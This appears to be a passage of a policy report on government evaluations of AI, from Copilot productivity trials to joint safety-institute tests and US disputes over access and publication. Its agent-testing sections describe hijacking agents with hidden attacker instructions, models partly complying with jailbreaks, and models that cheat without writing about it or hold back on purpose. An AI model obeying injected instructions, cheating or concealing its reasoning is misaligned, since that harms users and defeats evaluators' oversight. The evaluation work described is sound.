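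A minister told Parliament that the experiment had used a "robust methodology", according to UK Parliament's *AI in Government* (2025). The 7,115 replies are plenty for finding out what civil servants thought of Copilot. But a large sample doesn't correct an error that most people make in the same direction, and staff who hope to keep a product have a reason to rate it generously.

### What the diaries add up to

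The Department for Business and Trade asked licence holders to record every task they used Copilot for in one week, how long each one took, and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot. The department then corrected for two cases, counting the time spent as a loss if someone didn't use Copilot's output or did the task only because they had Copilot.

Someone who makes a slide in 30 minutes with Copilot, when it would have taken 90 by hand, saves an hour if they use the slide but loses half an hour if they discard it.

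The corrections cut the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6, and turned a saving of 1.5 hours on generating images into a loss of half an hour. The saving on drafting documents held up best, at 1.3 hours. The corrections may be slightly too large, because an extra task can be worth doing. For example, meeting notes that nobody would otherwise have written take time, but they can be useful to somebody who missed the meeting.

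These results are close to the 26 minutes a day, although they look different. Multiplying the corrected average for each kind of task by how often it appears in the diaries gives a little over 600 hours. That is about 2 hours a week for each of the 300 diary keepers, or roughly 25 minutes per working day.

Staff in both trials seem to have reported similar time savings. The Department for Business and Trade warns that its findings are not comparable with those of other departments, which had different aims and methods, so the similarity may be partly coincidence. The trials' conclusions differ mainly because the department also examined whether the time savings had produced any benefit.

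The evaluators asked six colleagues without licences, who hadn't noticed any improvement in licence holders' productivity. Some licence holders had put the time they saved into more strategic work, and others had used it for training or a lunchtime walk. The evaluators say that productivity wasn't a key aim and that they collected little data on it, so their finding of "no evidence" is weak evidence that productivity stayed the same.

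The Government Digital Service couldn't establish how staff spent the saved time either. Eighteen people who each save 25 minutes save a full working day in total, but their employer gains a day's work only if they use most of those short periods for something useful.

### Staff estimates and timed tasks

A diary keeper knows roughly how long a task took with Copilot but has to guess how long it would have taken without it. To check these guesses, the Department for Business and Trade watched 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. A colleague who didn't know who had used Copilot then marked the work out of 5.

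| Task | Minutes with Copilot | Minutes without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising two reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Writing an email | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Making a slide | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Copilot users produced a better summary in less than a third of the time. They also finished the slide faster, but it was much less accurate, and a slide with wrong figures may waste more time than Copilot saved. In Excel they were slower and less accurate, although data analysis was among the tasks where Copilot saved time according to the diaries.

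The department was too generous in concluding that the observed sessions followed similar trends to the diaries, which suggested to it that bias in the diaries was small. By its own account, the results for Excel and slides conflict with the diaries. However, each average in the table comes from only two or three people, so one slow typist could change it a lot. The department treats the sessions as supplementary evidence for this reason. The sessions do show the quality of the work, which a survey of time saved leaves out.

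In the diaries, 22 percent of respondents said that Copilot had presented false or misleading information to them as fact, 43 percent said it hadn't, and most of the rest didn't know or didn't answer. Some of the 43 percent may have received false information without noticing.

### Volunteers and comparison groups

About 70 percent of the licence holders at the Department for Business and Trade had volunteered, and the department chose the rest at random. Satisfaction did not differ between the two groups. But only 54 of the diaries, or 18 percent, came from people chosen at random, and those who filled one in may have been the keener ones.

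The Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation of the whole-of-government trial of Copilot for Microsoft 365* (2024) covers an earlier Australian government trial, which ran from January to June 2024 with over 5,765 licences. The Digital Transformation Agency states that it did not assign licences at random and that agencies nominated the staff. More than 2,000 participants from over 50 agencies contributed, according to its *Evaluation findings*. Participants worried about dependence on one supplier and the environmental cost, and one feared that colleagues would "lack deep knowledge of topics". Some agencies also did their own studies, such as the Australian Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative AI (Copilot) in The Treasury*.

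Britain's Department for Work and Pensions went further by surveying people who did not have Copilot. Its report, *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), covers 3,549 office staff who had licences between October 2024 and March 2025. The department compared survey answers from 1,716 of them with answers from 2,535 colleagues without licences in similar grades and business areas, and estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day.

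The unadjusted estimate of the time saved was 10 minutes. Adjusting for grade, age, job and health hardly changed it, but adjusting for interest in AI raised it from 11 minutes to 19. This may be because, as the department argues, AI enthusiasts spend longer on these tasks anyway, which hides part of the saving in an unadjusted comparison. But the department asked users about their initial interest only after they had used Copilot for months, and it accepts that the experience may have affected their answers. If people who liked Copilot remembered being more interested than they were, the adjustment would be wrong by an unknown amount.

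The 19-minute figure is an average over eight kinds of task, such as writing emails and searching for information, and the separate estimates add up to 155 minutes a day. When the department asked users directly how much time Copilot saved them, only 30 percent said more than an hour. This gap suggests that the two groups differed in their work, or in how they filled in the survey, in ways that the adjustments missed. Readers also cannot compare the 19 minutes with the cross-government trial's 26, because the 26 was meant as a total for the day.

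The department acknowledges that using volunteers may have made Copilot look better than it is, that it had no measurements from before the trial, and that all its outcomes were self-reported. A trial could avoid the bias from using volunteers by randomly choosing which of them get licences at the start and giving the rest theirs three months later.

For programmers, the Government Digital Service's *AI coding assistant trial* (2025) combined surveys with telemetry (automatic records of use). The trial offered 2,500 licences from November 2024 to February 2025. *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official* (Markson, 2025) reported that more than 1,000 people took part. Telemetry can show how often a programmer accepts a suggestion, but not how long the same code would have taken to write without it.

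### A product that changes during the trial

Microsoft added features to Copilot during the cross-government trial. The most important were "agents", assistants that a department can connect to its own documents. The Government Digital Service left them out of its research because they arrived partway through. Microsoft also renamed the Copilot app, which confused some users. Some departments handed out licences a month late, and Christmas disrupted the last month, so the three-month trial was much shorter for some staff.

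Late licences and holidays probably reduced the savings, while the novelty of a new tool may have increased them. The Government Digital Service wrote that such factors "have not changed the overall outcome and positive findings", but it had no comparison group to check this against.

The Department for Work and Pensions published its results ten months after its trial ended, and it cautions that newer versions of Copilot may perform differently. A buyer in late 2026 can learn from these trials which tasks to check and how much training people need, but the time savings were measured on a product that has since changed.

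### UK AISI's pilot on workplace tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) avoided the problem of volunteers by assigning access to AI at random in its pilot *AI and the future of work*, published in February 2026. It recruited 500 people online, gave each one or more of four invented work tasks, and let half of them use a language model from early 2025. AI programs marked the answers, and people marked a sample as a check.

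Those with AI scored 25 percent higher on average and earned 61 percent more points per minute. Together, these figures imply that they took about 22 percent less time (1.25 ÷ 1.61 ≈ 0.78). The pilot was too small for this difference in time to be statistically significant, so its result doesn't contradict the civil servants who said that Copilot made them faster.

The effect varied by task. AI improved quality by 22 percent in monitoring information and by 23 percent in drawing up technical specifications. It cut the time taken to explain information to others by 42 percent, without a significant change in quality. It made no significant difference to planning and prioritising work, which was the most open-ended of the four tasks and the one where human and AI markers agreed least.

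UK AISI calls these results preliminary and says it can't be sure they would apply to whole occupations. The participants did self-contained exercises that required no specialist knowledge. Civil servants need background knowledge, such as which of last year's papers the minister disliked, and in both British Copilot trials policy staff complained that the assistant handled nuance and context poorly.

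### Frontier models in the government's own cyber defence

A model's success on a simulated network doesn't establish that it will find flaws in the software a government runs. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reported in June 2026 that nine public organisations had spent a month testing whether models could find such flaws. The centre, a partnership between the NCSC and what was then the science department, held weekly sessions where teams used frontier models to search code that departments had already published.

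The teams built their own tools. One tool passed each codebase through six AI agents in turn, and each agent challenged the previous one's conclusions. Another ran ordinary scanning software first, then used models to investigate the leads and determine whether an attacker could combine several small flaws to get in.

They reported 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 per finding. That cost excludes staff time, and some of the flaws were already known or blocked by other protections. The centre did not break the findings down by severity, but it said departments had fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

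One serious flaw was in a project behind an important digital service. An outsider could post a specially written comment on a proposed change to the code, and an automated process would run part of the comment as a command. The attacker might then have stolen passwords and access tokens, and used them to approve changes to the project.

Unlike tests in which a model only has to find a flag, the trial used real code, so people had to check whether each reported flaw existed and whether an attacker could use it. The agents reported flaws far faster than people could check them, and every confirmed flaw still had to go through the normal repair process. How a team organised this work mattered more than which leading model it used, according to the centre, so a ranking of models would have been little help.

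The trial shows that frontier models can help people find serious flaws in government code. The centre did not publish a comparison with human reviewers or with scanning software alone, so it is unclear how many of those flaws the usual methods would have missed. The centre plans a second phase that includes unpublished code.

UK AISI ran a similar trial on a working copy of its own research platform, described in *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*. The two-week project used less than £1,000 in tokens. One model used under £150 of that to find a five-step route by which an ordinary user could reach other people's data. Asking a model only to read the source code was the easiest method to start but took the most staff time, because experienced engineers had to weed out exaggerated reports.

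This exercise also provides some evidence on whether defenders would notice an AI attacker, which the cyber ranges had not tested. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity. A more advanced one detected some of it, including repeated attempts to get login credentials. The NCSC's judgement that defenders could probably detect such attacks may therefore hold only for organisations with good monitoring.

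### What 177,000 agent tools reveal about use

Participants in office trials know their employer is studying them. UK AISI has also looked for signs of how people use AI agents in general, by counting the tools that developers publish for these agents. A tool lets an agent do something outside the model, such as read a calendar, edit a file or send money. Many developers package their tools in "servers" that follow a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol, so that any compatible agent can use them.

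*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public servers and used a language model to classify them. The number of tools had grown from about 4,900 in January 2025 to that total in February 2026. Software and IT tools made up 67 percent of the total, and servers that mainly offered such tools accounted for 90 percent of downloads. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that take actions, rather than read or analyse data, rose from 27 to 65 percent of downloads. Tools for controlling a web browser or a whole computer drove much of the increase.

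Downloads are only a rough measure of use. A programmer whose system reinstalls a browser tool every night adds 30 downloads a month, while a company that installs it once and uses it a thousand times adds one. Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the servers and had to assume that each download meant one use of every tool on the server. He therefore relies on trends and shares, and suggests that the data may mostly reflect what developers are trying out.

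The public record also omits tools that companies build for themselves, which could include those for their most sensitive work. It can't show what an agent does with a general-purpose tool, since the same browser tool can book a train or download malware. The second gap is growing, because general-purpose tools rose from 41 to 50 percent of downloads over the period.

The method is better at giving early warning. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI added their own. The AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?* reports that servers with tools for making payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, which interests the Bank of England, the institute's partner in the project. The count shows that developers expect agents to spend money, but not how much agents have spent. A regulator would need data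 from the payment systems to learn that.

Even the early warning may not last if agents start to write their own tools as they need them, because those tools may never appear in a public collection. Stein found traces of AI assistance in 6 percent of new servers in January 2025 and 62 percent in February 2026.

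## Joint tests by several governments

British and Australian departments ran their Copilot trials separately and with different methods, so the results are hard to compare. Governments have tried to avoid this problem when testing AI models themselves by running some of the tests together.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024

In late 2024, UK AISI and CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their public release. According to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024), the two institutes had never before shared results from parallel tests of this kind. Both models are now far behind the frontier, so the tests matter mainly as examples of how two institutes can examine the same model.

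US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and tried to get past its safeguards. Their test of o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) covered the same abilities but not safeguards, and used a version without some of the protections OpenAI planned for the public release. The institutes compared both models with GPT-4o, o1-preview and an older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and also compared o1 with the upgraded Claude.

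Each institute ran its own tests. For hacking, US AISI used the 40 public tasks in Cybench, and UK AISI used 47 tasks, 32 of them private. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model solved at least once in ten attempts, according to the o1 report.

| Hacking tasks | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| US AISI, Cybench | 35 | 45 |
| UK AISI, "technical non-expert" level | 90 | 79 |
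| UK AISI, "apprentice" level | 46 | 46 or 36 |

The last cell has two figures because the report's summary and main text disagree.

o1 did better on the American test and Claude did better on the easier British tasks, but both leads could be due to chance. On Cybench, o1 solved every task that Claude solved and four more. If the two models were equally good, there would still be a 1 in 8 chance (2 × 0.5⁴) of all four of those tasks going to the same model. UK AISI considered the gaps in its own results to be within the margin of error. The mix of tasks may also matter, since three of the tasks o1 solved were cryptography puzzles that no other model solved. Someone who saw only the American result might have concluded that o1 was better at hacking in general.

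US AISI published its biology results, but UK AISI withheld its own. With software tools, Claude did slightly better than human experts on multiple-choice questions about DNA and protein sequences, but it did worse on questions about laboratory protocols. US AISI pointed out that once a model matches experts on such questions, uplift studies in a laboratory would be more informative.

The institutes had limited time to test each model and expected users to find better ways of running it later. They had tuned their testing software mainly for Claude, which could have put the other models at a disadvantage. The early version of o1 had trouble using tools, so staff added ways for it to recover from errors. The institutes declined to judge whether either model was safe or fit for release, and warned readers not to use the comparisons to choose a product.

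### One maths test, three scores

The international network held its first exercise in October and November 2024. US AISI, UK AISI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute (Singapore AISI) ran the same open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B, on the same public benchmarks. They expected the model to do well and wanted to find out whether all three institutes would get the same results.

Three government institutes initially got different scores for the same model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports scores of 89.9 percent from Singapore AISI, 94.8 from UK AISI and 96.4 from US AISI. Singapore's score implied nearly three times as many mistakes as the American one. The teams then compared their code and records, and traced the differences to limits on how much the model could write and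 to how the scoring software picked out the model's final answer. For example, software set to match "42" may mark "42 apples" wrong. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 percent.

The second disagreement came from differences in the instructions given to the model, not from a mistake. On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes some unanswerable questions, US AISI reported a score of 82.7, Singapore AISI 77.5 and UK AISI 73.3. US AISI had told the model to reason step by step and had spent time refining its instructions, while the others used basic ones. All three scores can be correct, because each describes the model with a particular set of instructions.

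### Safeguards in ten languages

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, whose first results came out in February 2025. Singapore AISI led it and tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English and nine other languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks.

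Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in languages other than English, but the results for every language were within about 10 to 15 percent of the English result. The models did worst against jailbreaks. In some languages, including Malay, Telugu and Kiswahili, they sometimes gave a warning but still supplied part of the harmful instructions.

Translation makes such comparisons difficult. If a Telugu prompt keeps an English name, it mixes languages in a way that a Telugu speaker might never write. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture, but an adapted prompt may be easier or harder than the original, so a difference in scores could come from the prompt rather than the model's safeguards.

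### Agents that leak data or commit fraud

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents and was the network's largest up to then. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) states that the exercise's purpose was to learn how to test agents and that the models' results were not the main focus. The paper doesn't name the models.

Singapore AISI led the part on data leakage and fraud, which had 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The tools were simulated, so an agent could not send a real email or move real money. The tasks were of three types:

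- A user asks for something harmful, such as a fake passport. The agent passes if it refuses.
- A user asks for something harmless, but an attacker tries to hijack the agent, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent passes if it does the task and ignores the hidden instruction.
- A user makes a harmless request that is easy to carry out unsafely, such as posting a set of tweets when one contains a password. The agent passes if it leaves out the password or asks what to do.

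Model A, a large closed model, passed 46 percent of the tasks on average, and Model B, a smaller open-weight one, passed 23 percent. The table shows the pass rates in four of the languages.

| Language | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 57% | 24% |
| French | 51% | 35% |
| Hindi | 48% | 26% |
| Farsi | 47% | 21% |

With 156 tasks, a pass rate near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. The margin for the gap between two languages is about 11 points if one treats them as separate samples, but may be smaller because the languages share translated tasks. None of the gaps between English and the other languages in the table is clearly larger than that, and English scores higher in some comparisons and lower in others. Model A's lead over Model B in English is 33 points, which is far too large to be due to chance.

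An agent's pass rate also fell when it failed a harmless task because it couldn't use a tool, so a low pass rate doesn't always mean that the agent was dangerous. In English, about 30 percent of the harmless tasks ended in such failures.

An agent can also look safer because it is less competent. On the leakage tasks, Model B's pass rate was 8 points higher in Farsi than in English. Canada's institute, which analysed the Farsi results, concluded that this was because the model was worse at following the hidden instructions in Farsi. The institute expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

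### Human and machine graders

People who knew each language graded the agents' work, and so did two AI models, C and D. Model C disagreed with the human graders on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and Model D on 23 to 41 percent. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In one case, a user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts, and the models classified the request as harmless.

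The effect on the overall pass rate depends on the direction of the disagreements:

machine pass rate − human pass rate = share wrongly passed − share wrongly failed

If, out of 100 tasks, a machine grader passes 20 that the human grader failed and fails 5 that the human passed, its pass rate is 15 points higher than the human's. If it instead passes 13 that the human failed and fails 12 that the human passed, it disagrees just as often, but its pass rate is only 1 point higher. The machine graders were usually more lenient than the human graders, so a test that relied on them alone would tend to make agents look safer than people judged them to be. In Mandarin, however, both machine graders were stricter.

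Human grades are also imperfect. The graders sometimes disagreed about whether a request was harmful, for example when an agent sent somebody's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. They could also look at the machine-generated grades, which the organisers kept on a separate sheet, and those who did may have become more likely to agree with them.

### Agents that hack

UK AISI led the other part of the exercise. It worked with the EU AI Office and Australia to test two more unnamed models, E and F, on Cybench and on Intercode, an easier set of 79 hacking tasks. The testers gave each model ten attempts per task and then changed one setting at a time to see which settings affected the score.

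The choice of benchmark mattered most. With standard settings, Model E succeeded in about 68 percent of its attempts on Intercode and 11 percent on Cybench. Doubling the token budget from 2.5 million to 5 million made almost no difference. Model E ran out of tokens in 81 percent of its failed attempts on Cybench, but it tended to repeat plans that had already failed, so with more tokens it only repeated them for longer.

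Seah and colleagues warned that this might not hold for more capable models, and UK AISI has since shown that it doesn't. So advice on how to run a test can go out of date, as can the test's results.

About half of the Intercode tasks (49 percent for Model E and 57 percent for Model F) had mixed results over ten attempts. This matters for the leakage and fraud tests, which gave each model only one attempt per task in each language. If an agent refused a request in French but carried it out in English, the cause could have been chance rather than language. France's institute looked for a pattern in such cases and did not find one.

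Mistakes by the testers caused some of the failures. The instructions for one Intercode task referred to a file called "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Signs of faults in the test environment, such as missing files, appeared in 13 percent of Model E's failures and 40 percent of Model F's. The models could still have solved these tasks in other ways, but their scores may be too low.

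The written account also has an error. In the detailed results, Model E got worse when the testers raised the "temperature", a setting that makes a model's output more random, while Model F hardly changed. The list of key findings reverses the two models.

### Results from other governments

Some test results from Japan, South Korea and the EU come from these exercises. Japan ran its own tests in Japanese during the second exercise. In the third, South Korea's institute tested Model A five times at each of eleven temperature settings and found no significant change in how safely it behaved. The institute also found that larger models generally passed more often than smaller ones, with one exception on the fraud tasks. The EU AI Office contributed to the hacking tests.

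Rules and guidance about testing are separate from reports of test results. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example, requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible but includes no scores for any model.

China is not a member of the network, but the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance helped lead an international project that assessed how well 24 countries have prepared for the risks of frontier AI. The project's report, by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, is based on public information about governments, not on tests of AI models. Most countries scored relatively well on institutions and less well on technical evaluation and on verifying that companies comply. Qiao and colleagues also call for countries to coordinate their model evaluations so that the results are comparable.

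### What a second laboratory adds

The maths exercise shows the main benefit of repetition, which is that it exposed an error in one laboratory's set-up. But it can expose only some kinds of error. A laboratory's score has three parts:

score = what a faultless test would give + errors all the laboratories share + the laboratory's own errors

Comparing scores between laboratories does not reveal errors they share. The wrong file name in Intercode could lower the score by about half a percentage point (0.4 ÷ 79) at every laboratory that used the same task files, and their scores would still agree. A lenient machine grader that they all use, or a benchmark whose answers the model saw in training, could also distort every laboratory's score without making the results disagree.

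Laboratories may also stop looking for errors once their results agree. The three teams reviewed each other's code because their scores differed. If an error in Singapore had produced a score of 95 percent, perhaps nobody would have checked. One remedy the network discussed is to write down the method before testing starts.

A second laboratory can find shared errors only if it uses different tasks or tools. The British and American institutes did this in 2024, and their disagreement about o1 and Claude showed how much the ranking depended on the tasks. Agreement is also more convincing when the tests differ. In the two institutes' joint report on Kimi K3, the model ranked behind the American leaders and ahead of GLM-5.2 on two quite different hacking tests.

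### What the network has agreed

In February 2026, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* set out eight points on which members agreed after meeting in San Diego the previous December. For example, evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it and publish enough detail for others to repeat it. They should also state how uncertain the results are, check the records for faults, and make the main findings understandable to non-specialists. NIST called this a "preliminary consensus" and added that CAISI would continue to advocate for American interests in the discussions.

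The members had not settled whether every test needs a theory of how the tested ability could lead to harm, what to prioritize when money is short, how much to disclose, how flexible a standard report template should be, or how to test a whole AI system and not just the model inside it.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in July, when members met in Seoul. It addresses the problem that the reading test had exposed. It recommends that evaluators always grade different models' answers in the same way, but allows them to tailor the instructions to each model to find out the most it can do. It also says they should check machine graders against human judgement on a sample of answers.

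The document covers only tests that a computer can run and grade, mostly tests of ability. It leaves out red teaming, behaviour tests, uplift studies and most of the problems specific to testing agents. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so a new testing company could use it to produce a sound benchmark score but would need other guidance to work out what the score means for a hospital or a bank.

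Three members proposed answers to the open questions, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. France's institute would start from the decision a test is meant to inform, run a quick, cheap test, and investigate further only if the first results justify it. Canada's favours as much openness as possible, except about material that could help an attacker, such as test questions on weapons or details of jailbreaks. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues for more testing of finished applications, because those are what people actually use. For example, two banks could build chatbots on the same model, and only one might leak a customer's balance.

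The members intend to work on agents next. In the 2025 exercise, machine grades differed from human grades more often for agents than they had for chatbots' answers, so any agreed method for grading agents will probably need a good deal of human checking.

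## Which systems are tested and which results are published

The international network has not agreed how much testers should disclose, so each government decides for itself. A government can test a closed model before release only if the developer grants access, and the public sees the results only if the government then publishes them. Access and publication both became political disputes in 2026.

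### Britain's access to new American models

UK AISI usually tests leading American models before their release, but it can't require companies to submit them. In early September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported fears in Britain that only the US government would end up reviewing frontier models. On the day of that report, however, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to an outside institute that had reviewed cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI.

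On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly relayed a Politico report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep their new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. An official gave the reason as "because they're American companies", which Stan (2026) also quotes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The official added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, so if the policy existed then, it did not rule out a British test.

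If UK AISI waits for American agencies to test a model first, it could still lose the chance to test before launch, because testers get so little time. UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). If a company has a model ready three weeks before launch and American agencies take all three, UK AISI can test it only after it is on sale. A late test is still useful to buyers and to people who defend networks. For example, UK AISI's October investigation of Mythos 5 included Opus 5.5. But a late test can't lead the developer to fix a flaw before the public has the model.

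The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had dropped its request 17 days after Politico's story. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carried the report and said neither President Trump's representatives nor the two companies had immediately commented. UK AISI has since published results for GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off, so it again has good access to at least one company's newest model.

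Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote on 17 November that only legislation could end UK AISI's reliance on goodwill. Ministers have proposed an inspection power, but it is not yet law. That power would strengthen Britain's position, but an American company might then face a British demand to hand over a model and an American request to wait. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported that the government was also preparing to call for international regulation, and the risk of such conflicts may be one reason why.

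### How much the testers can see

When a government is said to have "tested" a model, its testers may have had very different levels of access. Some can only type questions into the public product, while others get a version without filters or can inspect the model's internals. The table adapts Charnock and colleagues' scheme for classifying these levels.

| What the testers get | What they can find out | What stays uncertain |
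|---|---|---|
| The public service, after release | How the product treats ordinary customers | What the model could do without its filters |
| A version with the filters off | What the model can do when nothing blocks it | Why it failed the tasks it failed |
| Its visible reasoning as well | Whether a failure looks like a refusal or a lack of ability | Anything the model doesn't write down |
| Its internal numbers, and permission to retrain it | How likely rare answers are, and what retraining would bring out | Whether the testers chose the right tasks |

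Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 hacking tasks, and its filters block 50 of those 60. A tester who uses the public service sees 10 solves, which correctly measures what an ordinary customer could do with the model. A much weaker model that has no filters and can solve only 10 tasks would get the same score. The two models would look equally harmless in this test, but a jailbreak could unlock the first model's greater ability.

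With the filters off, the tester sees all 60 solves but still has to work out what caused the 40 failures. The model's written reasoning may show that it misread the instructions, gave up early or decided to hold back. But this evidence can be incomplete. UK AISI found that models had cheated without writing any reasoning about it.

Access to the model's internal numbers helps most with rare behaviour. If a model would give a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 90 percent chance of never seeing it (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905). A tester who can read the probabilities that the model assigns to possible answers doesn't have to wait for the model to produce that one. Permission to retrain the model lets testers examine what a thief could do by stealing and retraining it.

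Time and information also limit what testers can conclude. Public services cap how many requests a user may make, which can leave testers with too few runs for a statistically significant result. Charnock and colleagues found that the time outside evaluators had before release ranged from none to more than 20 working days. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. Charnock and colleagues try to define it by proposing three levels of access.

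### The June order and the unpublished framework

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on testing frontier models. It gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and defends secret government networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

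The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for early access. A participating developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order provides for nondisclosure terms and rules out any compulsory licence. Agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not provide for telling the public.

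The order doesn't mention CAISI, though it requires the agencies to consult the Commerce Secretary through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent body. According to Gizmodo, some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The order's tests cover only hacking, so being dangerous in biology or prone to attack outsiders would not make a model a covered model.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warned that a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short to reveal the risks.

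Events that month suggested that refusing might hurt a company. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a Commerce Department directive and restored them only after working with the government on their security. The White House then asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners, the first such request before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model". OpenAI complied, and it released GPT-5.6 more widely on 9 July.

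On 4 August, officials showed a draft of the framework to companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials didn't plan to publish it. They planned a public event to promote it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Some in the industry worried that firms not at the meeting wouldn't join the scheme because they knew too little about it.

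The White House completed its framework for testing AI models in August but had still not released it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By then the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued federal agencies for information about it (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but in early November The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had declined to produce key documents. Outsiders know that the government has a threshold for dangerous hacking ability, but they don't know what it is or which models have crossed it.

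### What the halt to CAISI's reports covered

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies put the order into effect. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's summary. The Journal did not name its sources, and a White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing results inside government.

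Nobody has published the instruction itself, so the best evidence of its scope is what appeared afterwards.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 May | CAISI publishes its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| 2 June | President Trump signs the executive order |
| 9 June | The Wall Street Journal reports the pause |
| 17 July | CAISI publishes its assessment of GLM-5.2 |
| 23 July | CAISI and UK AISI publish their assessment of Kimi K3 |
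| 28 October | The company Scale publishes a chemistry benchmark made in partnership with CAISI |
| 8 November | The Associated Press reports that CAISI has stopped publishing its research |
| 24 November | NIST asks for comments on CAISI's draft guide to uplift studies |

The pause clearly didn't stop all publication. It may have exempted Chinese models, or officials may have approved the two July reports individually. The instruction reportedly came amid fear that people would misuse advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos. That fear is little reason to withhold results on GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download, or on Kimi K3, which Moonshot planned to make downloadable within days of the joint assessment.

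CAISI has also continued to work on methods. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the chemistry benchmark, DualChem, as a way for agencies to judge the risks of AI models. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), the centre sought comments on how to test whether AI helps people do harm. Both give outsiders some idea of how the government might test a model, but don't include results for any particular American model.

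American models have appeared in CAISI's publications since June, but mainly for comparison with Chinese ones. The Kimi K3 assessment reports the leading American models' results as averages. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, their average was 28.5 of 32 steps, according to TechInformed. Three models that each averaged 28.5 steps would produce that figure, and so would two that always finished and one that averaged 21.5. A company choosing between American models, or worried about one of them, can't tell from the average how each model performed.

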